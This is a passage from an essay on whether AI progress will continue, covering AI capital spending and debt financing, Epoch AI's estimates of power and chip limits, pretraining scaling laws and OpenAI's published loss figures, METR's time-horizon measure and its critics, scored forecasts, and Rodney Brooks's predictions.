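Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. A company that spends more than its operations bring in has to borrow or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace, so its plans depend partly on what lenders believe about the future.

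Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this works for Anthropic. Investors committed $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic will lease, and about $15 billion more for data centers to house them. Much of this financing was arranged in early 2026, before the jump in revenue. The chip designer Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into use, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of that debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise pays 8.5%. Lenders without the promise are also repaid after the others, so the guarantee explains only part of the difference in rates.

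The lenders' bet looked better by May, when the revenue had arrived. But the guarantee means a supplier is helping to finance its own sales. Such orders can exceed what users want, so a chip order paid for with borrowed money is weaker evidence of unmet demand than a customer's payment.

### Power, chips, data and money

Satisfied customers are only one of the things that can end a trend, as the iPod's disks and Apple's taste for thin players showed. Epoch AI examined four physical and technical limits in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), and estimated the largest training run each would allow by the end of the decade:

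| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The limit in the last row exists because some steps in training must wait for others, however many chips are available. Considering all the limits together, the study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with power the first constraint and chip production the next. Starting from Grok 4, training compute would need to grow only about threefold a year to reach that size by the end of 2030.

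Training Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest models of 2024, took about 27 megawatts of power. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would use 5,000 times as much computation. In the study's projections, chips become four times as energy-efficient, simpler arithmetic doubles the savings, and training lasts three times as long, which together cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The estimated requirement is therefore roughly 200 times Llama's power, or about 6 gigawatts. US data centers of all kinds were then using about 20 gigawatts.

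Construction has kept up so far. Epoch AI found that the most computing power at any single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest known data center, in Memphis, now has the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. In a later update, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still judged that growth could continue to 2030. It listed a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons growth might not continue.

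Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI warns that companies can't keep lengthening them, because better methods would overtake a run that lasted too long. Overall growth could slow after 2027 unless companies add chips faster. *Slowdown After 2028* makes the more pessimistic argument that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, around the time developers run out of natural text to train on.

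Cost may limit growth in AI computing even if lenders remain willing. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their computing power about fourfold a year, while the world's total has roughly tripled. They can do this because they started with only 15–20% of the total. At that rate, they would be using about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require worldwide AI investment to more than double every year, even with better chips. If investment only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

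The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If the slowdown is real, chip rental prices should help show the cause. Rising prices would suggest that manufacturers can't meet demand, while falling prices would suggest that customers, or the investors funding them, don't want more computing power.

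## Whether AI ability kept rising

More computing matters only if it makes AI better. Brooks's fourth premise was that deep learning's success was an isolated event and that no known mechanism guaranteed further gains at regular intervals. Researchers have since found something close to such a mechanism, and we now have nine more years of results to compare with his premise.

### Scaling laws

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers and actions. A scaling law for pretraining is a fitted formula that relates the model's prediction error, or loss, to the model's size, the amount of data and the training compute. Researchers at OpenAI published the best-known early version for language models in 2020, three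 years after Brooks's essay.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the loss. Given the words "I really like", the model assigns a probability to the word that actually came next, "chocolate". It does the same for every token in a test text. The loss is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, divided by the number of tokens. A token the model gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave a 90% chance adds 0.11.

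In its simplest form, the scaling law for compute is

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the training compute and A and α are constants fitted to past models. E is the error that would remain however much computing one used, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The exponent α is small. Suppose it is 0.05, and call the removable part of the error 1 at the starting amount of compute:

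| Removable error | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 8.2 |
| 0.81 | 68 |
| 0.73 | 556 |

Each 10% cut in the error takes 8.2 times as much computing as the one before, and halving the error would take about a million times as much. If training compute grew fivefold a year, roughly its recent pace, the error would fall by 10% every 16 months.

This is a regular gain with a known cause, which Brooks said AI lacked. Developers also rely on it. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

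But a scaling law is a weaker guarantee than the halving behind Moore's law was. Brooks could explain why half a pile of sand still worked as a signal. Nobody has an equally simple explanation for why the power law must hold for a model ten times larger than any before it, so trusting it that far is also extrapolation. Even if the law holds, a company must keep multiplying its computing power to keep lowering the error, which again raises the question of who will pay.

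Better methods reduce the amount of computing needed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public training recipes and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used about a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's training compute, so the proportions may be different at full size. Brooks's description still fits these improvements, since no law governs how often they arrive.

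Loss is also an incomplete measure of a model's usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect. Even for pretraining, the formula predicts a future model's error but not what the model will be able to do.

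### OpenAI's record of its own loss

AI companies rarely publish their loss figures. OpenAI did on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), where its chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed loss as a shared measure for safety limits. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

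The improvement was far from steady. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Transformer recounts that headlines in late 2024 announced that scaling was dead. A year later, someone looking only at OpenAI's loss curve would have had good reason to agree.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research nonprofit METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Under a scaling law with steadily growing compute, the decline would slow, because each year's 10% drop would be 10% of a smaller number.

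One explanation for the steep slope is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. If so, the slope partly reflects a backlog and should ease once OpenAI has worked through it. Part of the curve's shape could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

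OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. At the new rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. That forecast extrapolates from less than a year of data from one company, and Brooks warned about this sort of extrapolation.

The ability of OpenAI's models rose a great deal between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their loss hardly changed, because the company was improving what it did after pretraining. When loss began to fall sharply in 2026, two broad indices of ability stayed on their earlier trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the gap between loss and ability, METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

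### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task, regardless of how long the AI takes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking a particular kind of file from a list, took people about a second. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a financial testing tool took eight hours. METR based the times on more than 800 attempts by people with relevant skills, totaling 2,529 hours.

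The researchers then ran 13 AI models from 2019 to 2025 on the tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and a and b are constants for that model. Each doubling of t lowers the log odds of success by b. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which success and failure are equally likely, which is 2^(a/b).

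In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 50 minutes. The length of tasks that the best models could complete at that success rate had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. At an 80% success rate, the tasks were about five times shorter, but the trend was much the same.

Growth then sped up. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. Doubling every seven months from 50 minutes would have given under three hours by then. The comparison is rough because METR had revised its set of tasks, but even the bottom of the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours. On the central estimates, the horizon doubled almost four times in a year, whereas iPod storage took about five years to double four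 times.

The top of the range for Opus 4.6 was 66 hours because the test had too few tasks hard enough to find the model's limit. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded set of 228 tasks as nearly saturated. Once models score 100% on a test, their scores can't rise any further, even if the models keep improving.

Testers call this saturation, but it is unrelated to demand saturation. The iPod's storage itself stopped growing at 160 GB, and Apple could have measured a larger disk. A test score can't rise above 100% even if ability keeps rising, so measuring further gains requires a harder test.

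METR published an updated time horizon plot in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot and says that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. However, the staff rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

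### How far to trust the horizons

A time horizon is a statistical estimate, and critics have questioned nearly every step in producing it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that longer tasks aren't always harder for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes, so some of the gains by later models fell within this easier range. The easier range can't account for the growth from 50 minutes to 12 hours. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

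METR had no usable human timing for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the timings could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test with the data whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

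How long a task takes also depends on who does it. On some of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A job that takes a contractor 12 hours might take a maintainer about 40 minutes to two and a half hours.

The most damaging criticism comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares METR-style horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on tasks from their own employees. Naam estimates that, at 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. That implies real horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

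Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from another index, so these ratios are approximate. Employees may also hand over tasks that nobody could complete as described, which would make an 80% success rate very hard to reach. Still, measurement error is unlikely to explain all of a gap this large. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. Kwa and colleagues had already found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

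A constant gap would not change the trend, since a quantity that is always a thirtieth of another doubles just as often. Kwa and colleagues found similar rates of improvement on messy and tidy tasks. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. A few months of data are not enough to establish this, but if the slower growth continues for another year or two, the time-horizon trend will be a poor guide to what AI can do in an office.

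Epoch AI also found that three of its four measures of ability accelerated around the time that companies began training models to reason at length. The fourth stayed on its earlier trend. It is based on a test that allows models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools.

### Forecasts against results

Many people made dated forecasts of AI progress, which can be compared with extrapolation. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. Most, including Todd, had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did over the previous 18 months.

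| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
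| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, and most correctly expected little effect on output or employment so far.

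Todd's explanation for the misses bears on Brooks's argument about extrapolation. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster for about a year, and nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast a rate between the old and new ones, but extending the new trend would have been more accurate.

So for 18 months, doubting the trend was the bigger mistake. But at a doubling time of four months, 18 months covers only four or five doublings, about as many as the iPod's whole run. Someone who scored iPod forecasts in September 2007 would have found that forecasters who extended the trend had beaten those who expected it to stop, yet a year later the largest iPod had less storage. The questions in Todd's review also overlap, because better reasoning models raised scores in mathematics and programming and brought in revenue too. Five forecasts that were too low are therefore not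 five separate pieces of evidence. The review can't show whether the trend will hold in 2028.

### Brooks's view by 2026

Brooks also scores his own forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. His seventh review was *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025). Around then he began adding what he calls "hemming and hawing" when something seemed to arrive earlier than he had predicted but wasn't what its promoters had promised. Waymo's taxis are an example, since people can still intervene remotely. The distinction is reasonable, but it also gives Brooks more say in whether he was wrong.

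In the January 2026 scorecard, Brooks added five ten-year predictions, on subjects including large language models and humanoid robots. That summer he reviewed the old list in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Many of the old predictions take the form "no earlier than" a certain year. They are good protection against hype, but they can fail only if a technology arrives early. For example, a prediction that something won't happen before 2028 is correct even if it never happens.

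In 2018, Brooks predicted that general agreement on the "next big thing" after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. As of late 2026, most progress in AI still comes from neural networks.

Brooks comes closer to acknowledging this in his recent essays. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he wrote that once decades of research have produced a solid technology, a "gold rush phase" often follows, with major improvements on essentially the same idea every six months or so. That allows for much more progress than the isolated event he described in 2017. But gold rushes end, and on his account each improvement can be smaller than the last.

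Brooks went further in November in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, which grants that neural networks and reinforcement learning are having "tremendous success after success". He compares them to steam power, which pumped water out of mines from 1712 and later drove factories, ships, trains and power stations. By about 1900 steam was no longer the best answer to new problems, and it was no use for airplanes. He writes that current machine learning may also reach its limits, but nobody knows when.

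Other engines replaced steam even as people wanted more mechanical power than ever. The comparison also shows how little Brooks's warning implies about timing. Someone who said in 1750 that steam would eventually be replaced would have been proved right about 150 years later. No result from the next ten years of AI could prove Brooks wrong on this point, so his warning is a poor basis for a forecast, though it is a good reason to fund research on alternatives.

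"Isolated event" was a bad description of what followed 2017. Deep learning kept improving for nine years, first through larger pretraining runs, then through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning while OpenAI's pretraining stalled, and then through pretraining again. Brooks was right that no law guaranteed this. Companies had to find each new way to improve the models, and they might have failed. But he expected little regular progress because none was guaranteed, and there was in fact a great deal.

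Brooks's best reply is that a trend can hold for years and still end, as Moore's law did after half a century. He can add that nearly all of this evidence comes from work done on a computer. An AI could do every task in METR's original study by typing commands. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, which is why AI has improved so quickly at mathematics and coding.

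Robots have no such advantage. Brooks, whose company iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, wrote in the summer of 2026 that no laboratory had shown a robot that could get around almost any American house, with its stairs and clutter, and that no one had reliably demonstrated one that could help an elderly person into and out of bed. In 2018 he predicted that robots offering several kinds of physical help to the elderly would arrive no earlier than 2028. He now thinks they are much further away than that.
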